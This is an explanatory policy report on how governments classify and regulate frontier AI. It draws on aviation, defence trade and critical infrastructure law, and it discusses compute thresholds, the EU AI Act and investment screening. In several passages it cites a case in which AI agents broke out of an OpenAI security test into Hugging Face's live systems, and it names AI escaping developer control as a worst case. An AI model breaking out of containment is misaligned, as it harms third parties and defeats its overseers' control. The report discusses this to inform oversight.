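# Regulating frontier AI as a strategic technology: lessons from aerospace, defence and critical infrastructure

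## Strategic technologies and the three kinds of regulation compared

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. Governments have begun to treat these models as strategic technologies, like combat aircraft, satellites and power grids, and officials have looked to three older fields of law for rules. Aviation law sets the conditions under which an aircraft may fly. Defence trade law controls who may buy weapons and related technology, or learn how to make them. Critical infrastructure law covers systems, such as electricity and water supply, whose loss would seriously harm a country's security, economy or public safety. Legislators built these fields separately and for different reasons, and a rule that works well in one may do little for AI if the reason for it does not apply.

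### Frontier models and their weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science, uses "general-purpose AI" for models that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images and video, and carrying out actions on a computer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) distinguishes generality from capability, since a model with modest abilities across many tasks is general-purpose but far from the frontier. In October 2023, the UK government defined frontier AI as models at or above the level of the most advanced of the day, which were then mostly very large neural networks of a design called the transformer. Under that definition, a model can stop being frontier without changing, because a better one has appeared. California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) instead uses a fixed threshold, counting a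 broadly trained model as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions whose result depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. Developers run enormous amounts of text through the network. At each point the network produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the training software computes an error, usually L = −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The error is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The software then works out how L changes with each weight w and moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the error, replacing it with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. The model's abilities come from repeating this over trillions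 of words, not from anyone writing them in by hand.

One chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach California's threshold, and thirty thousand such chips at full speed would need about 39 days. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for borrowing from nuclear governance because outsiders can detect and measure training on this scale and few organisations can afford it. That argument is now somewhat weaker, because a count of operations in the initial training run captures less of what makes a model capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that, since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training (further training after the initial run) and from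 extra computation when the model is in use.

Training produces a file of the model's final weights, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model. Most customers of the leading companies have only hosted access, meaning they send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers. The developer can log or refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model altogether, which is why the US government could have Anthropic restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models it considered a cyber risk. But someone who has the weights can run the model privately, retrain it to remove its safeguards and pass on copies, and nobody can recall it.

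Some developers publish their models' weights deliberately. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the 2026 safety report, notes that misuse of these open-weight models is harder to prevent and to trace. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that they lag the leading models by less than a year. If a published model matches a restricted hosted model within that time, the government's restriction will have delayed access to that ability only by months.

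### What makes a technology strategic

Almost any industry can call itself strategic, and many do when they want subsidies. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, tried to tighten the word. They reserve it for assets that warrant attention at the highest levels of the state, and they treat the degree to which an asset is strategic as a product of three factors:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

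Importance is the asset's military and economic worth. An externality is an effect on people other than the buyer and the seller, which firms have little reason to consider when they decide what to make or whom to buy from. Nationalization is the degree to which that effect falls on one's own country rather than on everyone, rivals included; the term does not refer to state ownership here. Because the factors are multiplied, the product is near zero if any one of them is. Bread, for example, is vital, but where many farmers and bakers compete, the market supplies it without help from the head of government.

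Ding and Dafoe describe three ways such externalities arise. Know-how can accumulate, as with aircraft engines, so the leading country tends to stay ahead and latecomers face high entry costs. A technology can serve as infrastructure for the rest of the economy, with benefits far beyond what its maker can charge for. Or a country can come to depend on an import, such as oil, that a few foreign suppliers could cut off.

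Frontier AI has a plausible claim on all three grounds. Its military value is easiest to see in cyber operations, since a model that finds flaws in software is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. *A Playbook for AI Policy*, from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, expects future models to be "instrumental military assets". On the economic side, Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* warns of "AI coercion", in which one state influences another by using or withholding the AI systems and hardware on which its grids, banks and hospitals rely. Russell and McGravey (2025) compare AI to petroleum in the title of *Digital oil*, though the comparison fits chips better than models. A country that holds a copy of a model's weights can keep using them, but a supplier can still deny it new chips and newer models.

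Frontier AI has few suppliers at every level. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* describes the frontier as a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Further down the supply chain, IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* estimates that NVIDIA has 80 to 95% of the market for AI chips, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and that a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines TSMC needs. This concentration gives leverage to the governments with authority over those firms and leaves everyone else exposed.

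A technology can also harm people who took no part in the transaction. Benaich's report describes a 2026 case in which AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of an internal OpenAI security test and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had no part in running the test or buying the product. Such harm is also an externality, but preventing it is a very different reason for a government to act than staying ahead of a rival.

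### Protecting the asset and protecting the public

The word "strategic" covers two aims. A government may want to protect the technology from rivals, by keeping it, the know-how and the lead at home, or to protect the public from the technology. The Manhattan Institute's playbook asks policymakers to retain the American advantage and to stop AI companies from compromising national security and public safety, and it accepts that these goals are in tension. A government protecting its lead will favour secrecy and speed, while one protecting the public will want outside testers, published accident findings and, sometimes, delay. The aims coincide in places, most clearly over theft, because a country whose model weights are stolen loses its advantage and a dangerous tool ends up in unknown hands.

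Aviation law mainly serves to protect the public. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants the probability of a critical system failure kept below one in a billion flight hours. The manufacturer has to show that its design meets this standard, which is the same whatever the nationality of the airline buying the aircraft. Countries share their standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency with 193 member states, because a safer foreign fleet benefits everyone who flies.

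Under defence trade law, whether a sale is allowed depends almost entirely on the buyer. Ding and Dafoe describe the US export regime as tied to military end uses and end users. An official considering a sale of night-vision sights will want to know who will receive them and how they will be used. The quality of the sights hardly matters, and if anything a reliable sight is more worrying in an adversary's hands.

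Infrastructure law combines the aims of protecting national security and protecting the public. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022 so that operators of essential systems would tell the government when hackers got in. Such reports help officials defend a national asset against foreign states and help keep the water running for the people who rely on it. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* observed that, four years after passage, a reportable incident still had no settled definition, and argued that enforcement depends on settling such terms.

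The same product can fall under more than one of these laws. An airliner's engine needs safety certification before it carries passengers and may need an export licence before it goes abroad, and meeting one requirement does not satisfy the other. Similarly, passing a safety test would not make an AI model suitable for export to a rival, and a model that never leaves the country could still harm people there.

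### From classification to compensation

Behrens and Özcan compared oversight of nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation and found much the same pattern in each. The state decides how much risk is acceptable, the maker has to prove that its product stays within the limit, and inspectors come back repeatedly. Where there is a licence, the agency can also take it away. Adding the steps that matter most in defence and infrastructure gives a sequence of seven:

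1. Classify. Officials place a product, a company or a sector in a legal class, and the class fixes the duties that follow.
2. Control transfer. The holder needs permission to send the item abroad, and often to share the drawings and know-how as well.
3. Approve. A regulator examines the evidence and decides whether the product may enter use. For an aircraft design the result is a type certificate.
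4. Inspect. Officials or licensed auditors check factories, operators and records for as long as the product is in service.
5. Secure. The maker and its suppliers guard against theft, sabotage and spying.
6. Investigate. After an accident, a public body looks for the cause, and regulators may change the rules for everyone.
7. Compensate. Courts, insurers or a statutory fund settle who pays the victims.

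"Acceptable" risk is never zero. According to Behrens and Özcan, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has operators show that the chance of core damage at a reactor is below 10^-4 a year. A hundred reactors exactly at that limit would average one such accident a century. Britain's nuclear regulator relies less on fixed numbers and has operators submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to show that any further cut in risk would cost far more than it was worth.

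In late 2024, AI companies were setting their own limits, and states tested models only if the companies let them. Behrens and Özcan, writing at the time, called this an inversion of normal practice. The US has since moved towards approval and inspection. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious bills before the US Congress in early December 2026, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. They also report that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Work on the security step can draw on much existing practice. RAND, an American research organisation, examined seven US security compliance regimes, including those for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, for lessons that might apply to frontier AI.

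The order of the steps suits aircraft better than AI models. An airliner that has never left the hangar endangers hardly anyone, so regulators can concentrate on the point just before it enters service. An unreleased model can already be stolen, as Behrens and Özcan note, and the agents that reached Hugging Face did so from inside a test. Security and some form of inspection therefore have to begin before a frontier model is ready for approval.

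### The "security-critical" category

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes calling a sector "security-critical" if its worst plausible case involves at least thousands of deaths within months. The four sectors Ortega puts in this class are civilian nuclear power, aviation, life sciences research that could also be used to cause harm (such as work on dangerous pathogens), and frontier AI development.

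The evidence for the older sectors combines recorded death tolls with modelled ones, and the two differ widely. A 1975 study for the US nuclear regulator estimated that the worst reactor accident would kill 3,000 people in a short time. Chernobyl killed 24 people within about a month, although one estimate adds 4,000 later deaths from cancer. An anthrax leak from a Soviet laboratory in 1979 killed 68 people, while one paper Ortega cites estimates that an escaped pandemic pathogen could kill tens of millions. In aviation, the collision of two airliners at Tenerife in 1977 killed 583 people, and only the attacks of September 11, 2001 killed thousands, with about 3,000 deaths. Aviation therefore qualifies as a strategic technology because people can use aircraft as weapons, a danger that a type certificate does little to address.

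The test also covers more than four sectors. Chemical manufacturing would seem to qualify, since the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands.

The worst cases for AI have not yet happened: help with building a biological weapon, a cyberattack that takes down an electricity grid, or a highly capable system that escapes its developer's control. Ortega accepted that public models did not appear to pose such dangers as of March 2025, but argued that the risk was rising because OpenAI had rated GPT-4o low risk in 2024 and Deep Research medium risk in early 2025. Two ratings by one company are weak evidence of a trend. Cyber capabilities have since grown as Ortega expected, though, far enough for the US government to intervene over particular models. Ortega concludes from the similar scale of harm that the older sectors' incident rules are good templates for AI. This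 holds only to the extent that an AI model, a file that anyone can copy in minutes, resembles a reactor or an aircraft in other respects too.

A technology can be strategic in Ding and Dafoe's sense without being security-critical. ASML's lithography machines are about as strategic as any civilian product, but no plausible accident with one would kill thousands of people. Frontier AI is arguably both, and the US government has already acted as though it is. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the government asked OpenAI to limit the preview of its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" during assessments of the model's capabilities. The request both restricted who could have the model and delayed its public release until after a test.

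## How governments classify advanced AI

The US government's request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 concerned a single model, but governments more often deal with AI through designation, which means formally classifying a technology, a company or a sector. American, European, British, Japanese and South Korean lists now include AI alongside nuclear reactors and spacecraft. Being listed may change nothing for the company that builds the model, or it may allow a minister to block the sale of the company's shares.

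### Lists that steer research money

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy revised its list of critical and emerging technologies in August 2026, for the first time since 2024. The list now has 14 areas, down from 18, according to CADE's *White House revises US critical technology priorities for national security*. Published as an appendix to the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), it covers technologies that "are or may become critically important to U.S. national security". One area, "AI and autonomy", includes foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks), swarms of cooperating systems, and methods for interpreting and controlling AI. Hypersonic missiles, nuclear energy and space technologies are separate areas.

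Officials put a technology on the list because they judge it important, with no set threshold or application process. Agencies should then devote part of their research to keeping the American lead in each listed area and give priority to security uses. Listing creates no new duties or permission requirements for companies that train foundation models. The White House presents leadership in AI as protection against a rival's surprise breakthrough and rejects "halting technological progress" as an alternative.

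The Pentagon has its own, shorter list. In a memorandum of November 13, 2025, Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, replaced fourteen critical technology areas with six, because the longer list "did not provide the focus" he wanted. The University of Arizona's *War Department refocuses AI, hypersonics and directed energy* lists the six, which include applied AI, biomanufacturing and hypersonics. The Pentagon runs "sprints" in each area to get prototypes into production, and for an AI company the list is mainly a guide to what the Pentagon wants to buy.

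Other governments also treat AI as a strategic technology. In October 2023 the European Commission issued a non-binding recommendation that member states assess the risks in ten critical technology areas, and it ranked AI among the four most sensitive. It chose the areas for their potential to transform the economy, their potential for military use and the risk that people would use them to violate human rights. Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 supports research on critical technologies in 20 fields, including AI and hypersonics. South Korea funds 12 national strategic technologies, including AI, next-generation nuclear power and aerospace. China sets its priorities through five-year plans and programmes such as "AI Plus", a 2025 policy for spreading AI through the economy.

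### Screening who may buy an AI company

Investment law has more force. Under Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021, buyers must notify the government of certain deals in 17 sectors, including AI, defence, civil nuclear power, and satellites and space. The duty applies to both British and foreign buyers when their stake in a company passes 25%, 50% or 75%. Such a deal is void if it closes without approval. The buyer can also be fined up to £10 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and individuals can go to prison.

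The 2021 regulations define the AI sector to include only companies that work on AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. A company whose models find software flaws would find it hard to argue that it falls outside this definition, as a chatbot developer might once have argued. Ministers can also call in a deal outside the 17 sectors if they see a security risk.

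The European Union published its own compulsory scheme for screening foreign investment in June 2026. Every member state must have a screening mechanism, and investors in the most sensitive sectors must file before they complete a deal. The national authority then has 45 days to decide whether to open a full investigation. The rules also cover purchases through a European subsidiary that a foreign investor controls. Most of the rules will apply from January 17, 2028, according to MLex's *Investment screening rules published in EU Official Journal* (2026). Noerr's *European Parliament votes on new FDI Screening Regulation* (2026) lists weapons, semiconductors, critical infrastructure and AI that meets certain criteria among the sectors where filing is compulsory. According to A&O Shearman's *EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul*, the AI criteria cover work on general-purpose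 models with systemic risk, a class from the EU's AI Act, or on AI suited to space or defence. The EU will therefore also use a class it created for safety duties to determine which takeovers need approval.

The United States regulates both inbound and outbound investment. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign purchases. Its legal category of "critical technologies" comes mainly from export control lists, not the similarly named White House list, and the White House wants Congress to widen it. For outbound investment, Treasury rules that took effect in January 2025 barred Americans from investing in Chinese developers of AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, and required them to report investments from 10^23 upwards. Congress has since put the outbound programme into statute. In Japan, foreign buyers must give notice before acquiring 1% or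 more of a listed company in certain sensitive sectors, some of which cover software. China has reviewed foreign investment in important information technology since 2021.

### Classes that bind the developer

The EU's AI Act has the most developed class of this kind. A general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning roughly that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes this once training has taken more than 10^25 operations. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria including test results, access to tools and number of users. It has said that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that act as agents. According to the text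 of the Act posted by the law firm Hannes Snellman, a developer may ask for reassessment six months after designation, and the Commission must keep a public list of the models in the class.

Developers in the class must test their models, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the office's powers, which include demanding documents, accessing models to evaluate them, and fining a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

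South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, has a similar class with a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and further conditions on the model's technology and risk. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised at least a year's grace before imposing any. In China, since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. These measures don't apply to a developer that keeps its model to itself, however capable the model is. Japan's 2025 AI law has neither a threshold nor fines, and relies on official advice and companies' cooperation.

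The table sorts the main classes by what follows from them.

| Jurisdiction | Class | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Critical and emerging technologies | White House judgement | Funding: guides federal research; no company duties |
| US | Pentagon critical technology areas | Pentagon judgement | Funding: guides military development |
| US | Outbound investment rules | Chinese AI developer; training compute or military use | Screening: investor must report or stay out |
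| US | Covered frontier model | Classified test of cyber capability | Voluntary review before release |
| California | Large frontier developer | A model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Duties: publish a safety framework, report incidents |
| EU | Critical technology areas | Commission recommendation | Guidance: governments assess risks |
| EU | General-purpose model with systemic risk | 10^25 operations, or Commission decision | Duties: test, reduce risk, report, secure |
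| EU | Sensitive investment (from 2028) | Foreign investment in a company working on such models | Screening: approval before completion |
| UK | Notifiable AI sector | Stake passing 25, 50 or 75% | Screening: approval before completion |
| China | Public generative AI service | Power to shape opinion or mobilise people | Duties: security assessment and filing |
| Japan | Specified critical technologies | Government judgement | Funding: supports research |
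| South Korea | National strategic technologies | Government judgement | Funding: supports research |
| South Korea | High-performance AI | 10^26 operations, plus further conditions | Duties: manage and report risks |

### Counting operations

Compute thresholds appeal to legislators because anyone who knows two numbers can estimate the answer. For each token of training text, the software does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. That gives

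training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25. This is 3.6 times the EU threshold and about a third of the Californian and South Korean ones. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024 with 405 billion parameters, is close to this example, and Meta reported a figure of 3.8 × 10^25 for it. The example model would cross the EU threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, just over a quarter of the way through training. Because the developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens before training starts, it can know months ahead that the duties will apply.

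By the same calculation, a strong model can fall below the EU threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, competed with the leading models of its day. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, and only those count in the calculation. Its initial training on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold.

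Training-compute thresholds also leave out the computation a model uses to answer questions, a gap that *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* emphasises (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). In September 2024, shortly before California's governor vetoed a bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations, OpenAI released o1, which did better on hard questions the longer it worked on them. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. The 400-billion-parameter model above does about 8 × 10^11 operations for every token it writes. If a user lets it reason for 100,000 tokens instead of 1,000, the answer takes a hundred times as much computation and may be far better, while the training count stays the same.

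Thresholds also catch too many models. As chips get cheaper, more companies pass a fixed line with models nowhere near the frontier, and regulators use scarce staff to oversee them. Californian legislators added a $100 million cost test to their bill partly for this reason. Legislators had picked 10^26 operations as a number they expected the next generation of models to exceed, and no one had found that models become dangerous at that level.

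A compute threshold also requires rules about what to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask how to treat the computation used to generate synthetic training data, runs that fail and restart, and models that might continue learning after release. The AI Act's recitals include computation used for synthetic data, but another legislature could exclude it, and the same model could then be covered in only one of the two jurisdictions. A company near the threshold would have reason to undercount its training computation, so regulators would have to audit its figures.

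### Testing for dangerous abilities

A capability trigger classifies a model by what it can do, which is what legislators care about. The US defines covered frontier models this way, and the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to judge a model's cyber abilities. Developers cannot calculate the result in advance the way they can with compute. Under the voluntary framework, they may ask whether a model in development is likely to qualify, as Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* explains.

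The main difficulty in classifying AI by what it can do is that dangerous abilities emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. A classification that depends on finding them may therefore take effect only after someone could have stolen or misused the model. Test scores also depend on the tools and thinking time that testers allow. A model that fails a cybersecurity test alone may pass when fifty copies work together.

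Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that if finding a dangerous ability brings regulation, a developer does better not to look, and the public depends heavily on developers' own testing. This problem is serious when the company runs the test, but much less so when the government does. Government testers still need access to the model and a reason to test it, and a compute threshold can easily provide that reason. The EU uses a presumption based on compute, with the power to designate models below the threshold. This makes more sense than either trigger alone, though it depends on the Commission noticing which models below the threshold should be designated.

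### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law single out companies instead. Their sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and a legislature could count only spending on chips, or combine it with research and development spending.

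One argument compares frontier AI with medicines and banks, which American law regulates differently. Regulators approve individual drugs because a drug changes little after it leaves the factory. They supervise the bank itself because its products change constantly and a failure in its internal controls can quickly make a sound product dangerous. On this argument, frontier AI is more like banking because developers update their models, connect them to other software and use them to build the next ones.

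Some risks come from how a company operates rather than from any single model. A company might guard a valuable training method badly and lose it to a foreign state, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also create a danger by connecting two fairly harmless models, one a skilled agent with no knowledge of pathogens and the other a weaker model with extensive knowledge of them. Rules about single models would not cover these risks. The Hugging Face break-in, which began inside OpenAI's own test, is another example.

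Classifying companies by their AI spending also has practical advantages. Legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods, and the list of companies that spend billions on AI changes more slowly than the list of leading models. A high threshold exempts small firms.

A $1 billion spending threshold would exempt small firms even when their models are dangerous. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at under $6 million. That figure excludes earlier research, but it suggests that a company could get close to the frontier for far less than $1 billion. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards may spend almost nothing. Meanwhile, a large firm could spend $1 billion on general-purpose models that never perform well and still face the full set of rules. Regulators would also have to define which spending counts, because a parent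 company can divide research among subsidiaries or rent chips from a partner.

The case for company-wide duties is therefore stronger than the case for using company size as the only trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves allow for a mixture, in which a model triggers the law and the duties then cover all of its developer's risky activities. California's law already partly does this. It identifies frontier developers by the compute used to train their models, then uses revenue to determine which of them must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally.

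### The "Super Intelligence" order

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order does not create a new legal class. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) shows that it defines the new term by pointing to the existing statutory definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, including a spam filter. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" much more narrowly, for a hypothetical intellect beyond the best human minds.

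Trump's order that US agencies call AI "super intelligence" has modest legal effects. Agencies must use the new term, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and advise on whether it should replace the one in the statute. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Six technology executives also signed the order, but their signatures add nothing to its legal force. The order places no new duties on developers and does not move any model into or out of a regulated class. As *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out, the Force, whose leaders were named in October, has no statutory authority either.

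Giella found that agencies have mostly complied, though some official pages use both terms. California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". The wording could matter more in a statute. Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence, and under the order's definition that ban would also cover spam filters. Representative Ted Lieu of California expects Congress to reserve the term for frontier language models that have reached superintelligence or are close to it.

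## Critical infrastructure status and what it would bring

Officials can also classify a technology as critical infrastructure, based on what would happen if it stopped working. In 2026, several American groups called on the president to give AI this status. In the United States, the status mainly entitles an industry to federal help, whereas comparable laws in the European Union and Australia impose duties and penalties.

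### How the United States designates a sector

Under the Critical Infrastructures Protection Act of 2001, a system qualifies as critical infrastructure if its "incapacity or destruction" would gravely harm the country. The president decides which sectors meet that test. Under a 2021 law, the secretary of homeland security reviews the list of sectors at least every five years and recommends changes. The president then either revises the list or tells Congress why not.

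The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps defend civilian networks and essential services, has proposed four tests for a new critical infrastructure sector. *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), a report by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, lists them. The sector must be a coherent group of assets with a common function, and its disruption must be debilitating. Its risks must be poorly managed under existing rules, and the coordination that comes with the status must offer a real benefit.

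President Obama set the current 16 sectors in 2013, and President Biden kept them in a 2024 memorandum, NSM-22. President Trump ordered a review of NSM-22 in March 2025, but American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) still described it in June 2026 as the governing framework. Each sector has a lead agency, formally a "sector risk management agency", which is the industry's main contact in government.

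| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| CISA | Chemicals; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
| Department of Energy | Energy |
| Department of Defense | Defence industrial base |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Health and Human Services | Healthcare and public health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater |
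| Agriculture; Health and Human Services | Food and agriculture |
| Homeland Security; Transportation | Transportation systems |
| Homeland Security; General Services Administration | Government services and facilities |

Companies in these sectors can get a lot of help from the government, often free of charge. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* lists help responding to attacks and staying in operation, security software, access to a federal network-monitoring system, and real-time threat intelligence. A 2002 law also protects information that companies volunteer about their weaknesses. Officials may not release it under freedom-of-information law, and nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit if the company submitted it in good faith.

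Designating a sector as critical infrastructure imposes few duties automatically. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* describes the arrangement as voluntary partnerships between government and business. The main exception is a 2022 law on incident reporting, which applies to the 16 sectors. To impose other duties, regulators need a separate statute. Pipelines, for example, belonged to a designated sector for years while the Transportation Security Administration offered their operators voluntary security guidelines. The agency did not issue binding orders, under its own transport security powers, until 2021, after criminals hacked Colonial Pipeline and the company shut down a main fuel line to the East Coast.

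Election systems are the most recent significant addition to the list of critical infrastructure. In January 2017 Jeh Johnson, then secretary of homeland security, made them a subsector of government facilities over the objections of several states, and promised that this would not lead to federal takeover or regulation. The designation brought free security scans and a centre for sharing threat information. In early 2025 CISA stopped funding that centre's election work, but the subsector remained on the list, which suggests that the value of the status depends largely on funding.

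### Regimes that bind the operator

The rules for the North American electricity grid go much further. After a blackout in August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, Congress made reliability standards compulsory. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, writes them. Teams drawn largely from the industry draft each standard, which then needs a two-thirds weighted majority in a vote of utilities and other interested parties. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves the text or sends it back. It can't write a standard itself, but it can order NERC to produce one on a given subject.

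NERC's cybersecurity standards sort a utility's computer systems by the damage their loss could do. The largest control centres count as high impact and many big power plants as medium. For systems in those two tiers, the utility must check for new security patches at least every 35 days, then install each relevant one within another 35 days or write a plan for limiting the risk. It must generally cut off a departing employee's access within 24 hours. Six regional bodies audit compliance, and penalties can exceed $1.5 million per violation per day. In 2019 NERC fined one group of utilities, which the press identified as Duke Energy, $10 million for 127 violations.

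Letting the industry draft its own rules brings in people who know how the equipment works, but it takes time. FERC ordered a supplier security standard in July 2016, and it took effect in October 2020, a delay about as long as the time from ChatGPT's release to the end of 2026. The process can move faster under pressure. After gunmen damaged a Californian substation in 2013, FERC gave NERC 90 days to write a physical security standard and approved it within the year. Even so, an AI standard that took nine months could arrive after the models it described had gone out of use.

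The EU's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, in most cases applies to companies automatically, without a decision about each one. It lists 18 sectors and generally covers every organisation in them with at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in annual turnover and assets. Those organisations must manage their cyber risks, including risks from suppliers, keep backups, control access to their systems and report serious incidents. Senior managers have to approve the measures and can be personally liable for failures. For "essential" entities, broadly the larger ones in the most critical sectors, national authorities can inspect even if nothing has gone wrong and can impose fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Enforcement depends on national laws, and many came late. In May 2025, seven months after the deadline, the European Commission formally warned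 19 member states that they had not fully put the directive into national law.

NIS2 covers cloud providers and companies that sell data-centre services, but it does not list AI developers as a sector. Its recitals exclude data centres that a company owns and runs for its own purposes. A developer that trained models in its own data centres would therefore fall outside this part of the directive, though it might be covered as a cloud provider if it also sold computing services to customers.

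Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 gives the government a power that few democracies have. If a serious cyber incident threatens the country's stability, defence or security, and no other law offers a practical response, the home affairs minister can authorise officials to demand information from an operator or order it to act. As a last resort, the minister can have the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, enter the operator's systems and change or remove software. The prime minister and the defence minister must agree, the operator must be unwilling or unable to deal with the incident, and the authorisation lasts at most 20 days. The agency may not use this power to retaliate against the attacker.

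One of the 11 Australian sectors is data storage and processing. A commercial provider falls under the Act largely because of its customers, for instance if it handles important business data for a power company or a government department. An AI company could be covered in the same way, without parliament deciding that AI was critical.

In September 2024 the British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, the first new category since space and defence in 2015. The designation itself imposed no duties on operators; Britain added those later. The government promised a dedicated team of officials to watch for threats, priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre and help in emergencies. It also presented the change as a reason to invest, and in the same announcement welcomed a proposed £3.75 billion data centre in Hertfordshire.

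The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers introduced in Parliament in November 2025, would impose the obligations. As introduced, it covers data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts for sites that a company runs only for itself. Operators would have to manage risks and report incidents under the supervision of Ofcom, the communications regulator. The most serious breaches could bring penalties of £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. Because the ten-megawatt rule applies to private sites, the bill would cover a developer's own training centre, which NIS2 might not. Both laws protect the building and its networks but don't require operators to assess what the models inside can do.

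### The case for an AI sector

In their August 2026 report for Americans for Responsible Innovation, Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov define the AI sector as organisations, facilities, technologies and industries whose main purpose is to develop, train, deploy or run AI systems. They divide it into four parts: models, including their weights and surrounding software; data centres; the design and manufacture of specialised chips; and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. Outside infrastructure also counts if it is built specifically for AI, such as a power plant on a data centre's site. The definition is very broad, covering AI developers such as Anthropic as well as chip designers such as NVIDIA.

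Their main argument is that shared AI models could cause cascading failure. Hospitals, banks and utilities increasingly run software built on models from a handful of companies, so a single flaw could affect all of them at once. Suppose that ten hospitals each depend on an AI system with a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the systems are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is 0.01^10, or one in 10^20. If all ten use the same model and only the model can fail, the chance is 1%. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but with a shared model all ten systems fail on the same day, so no hospital can send its patients to another.

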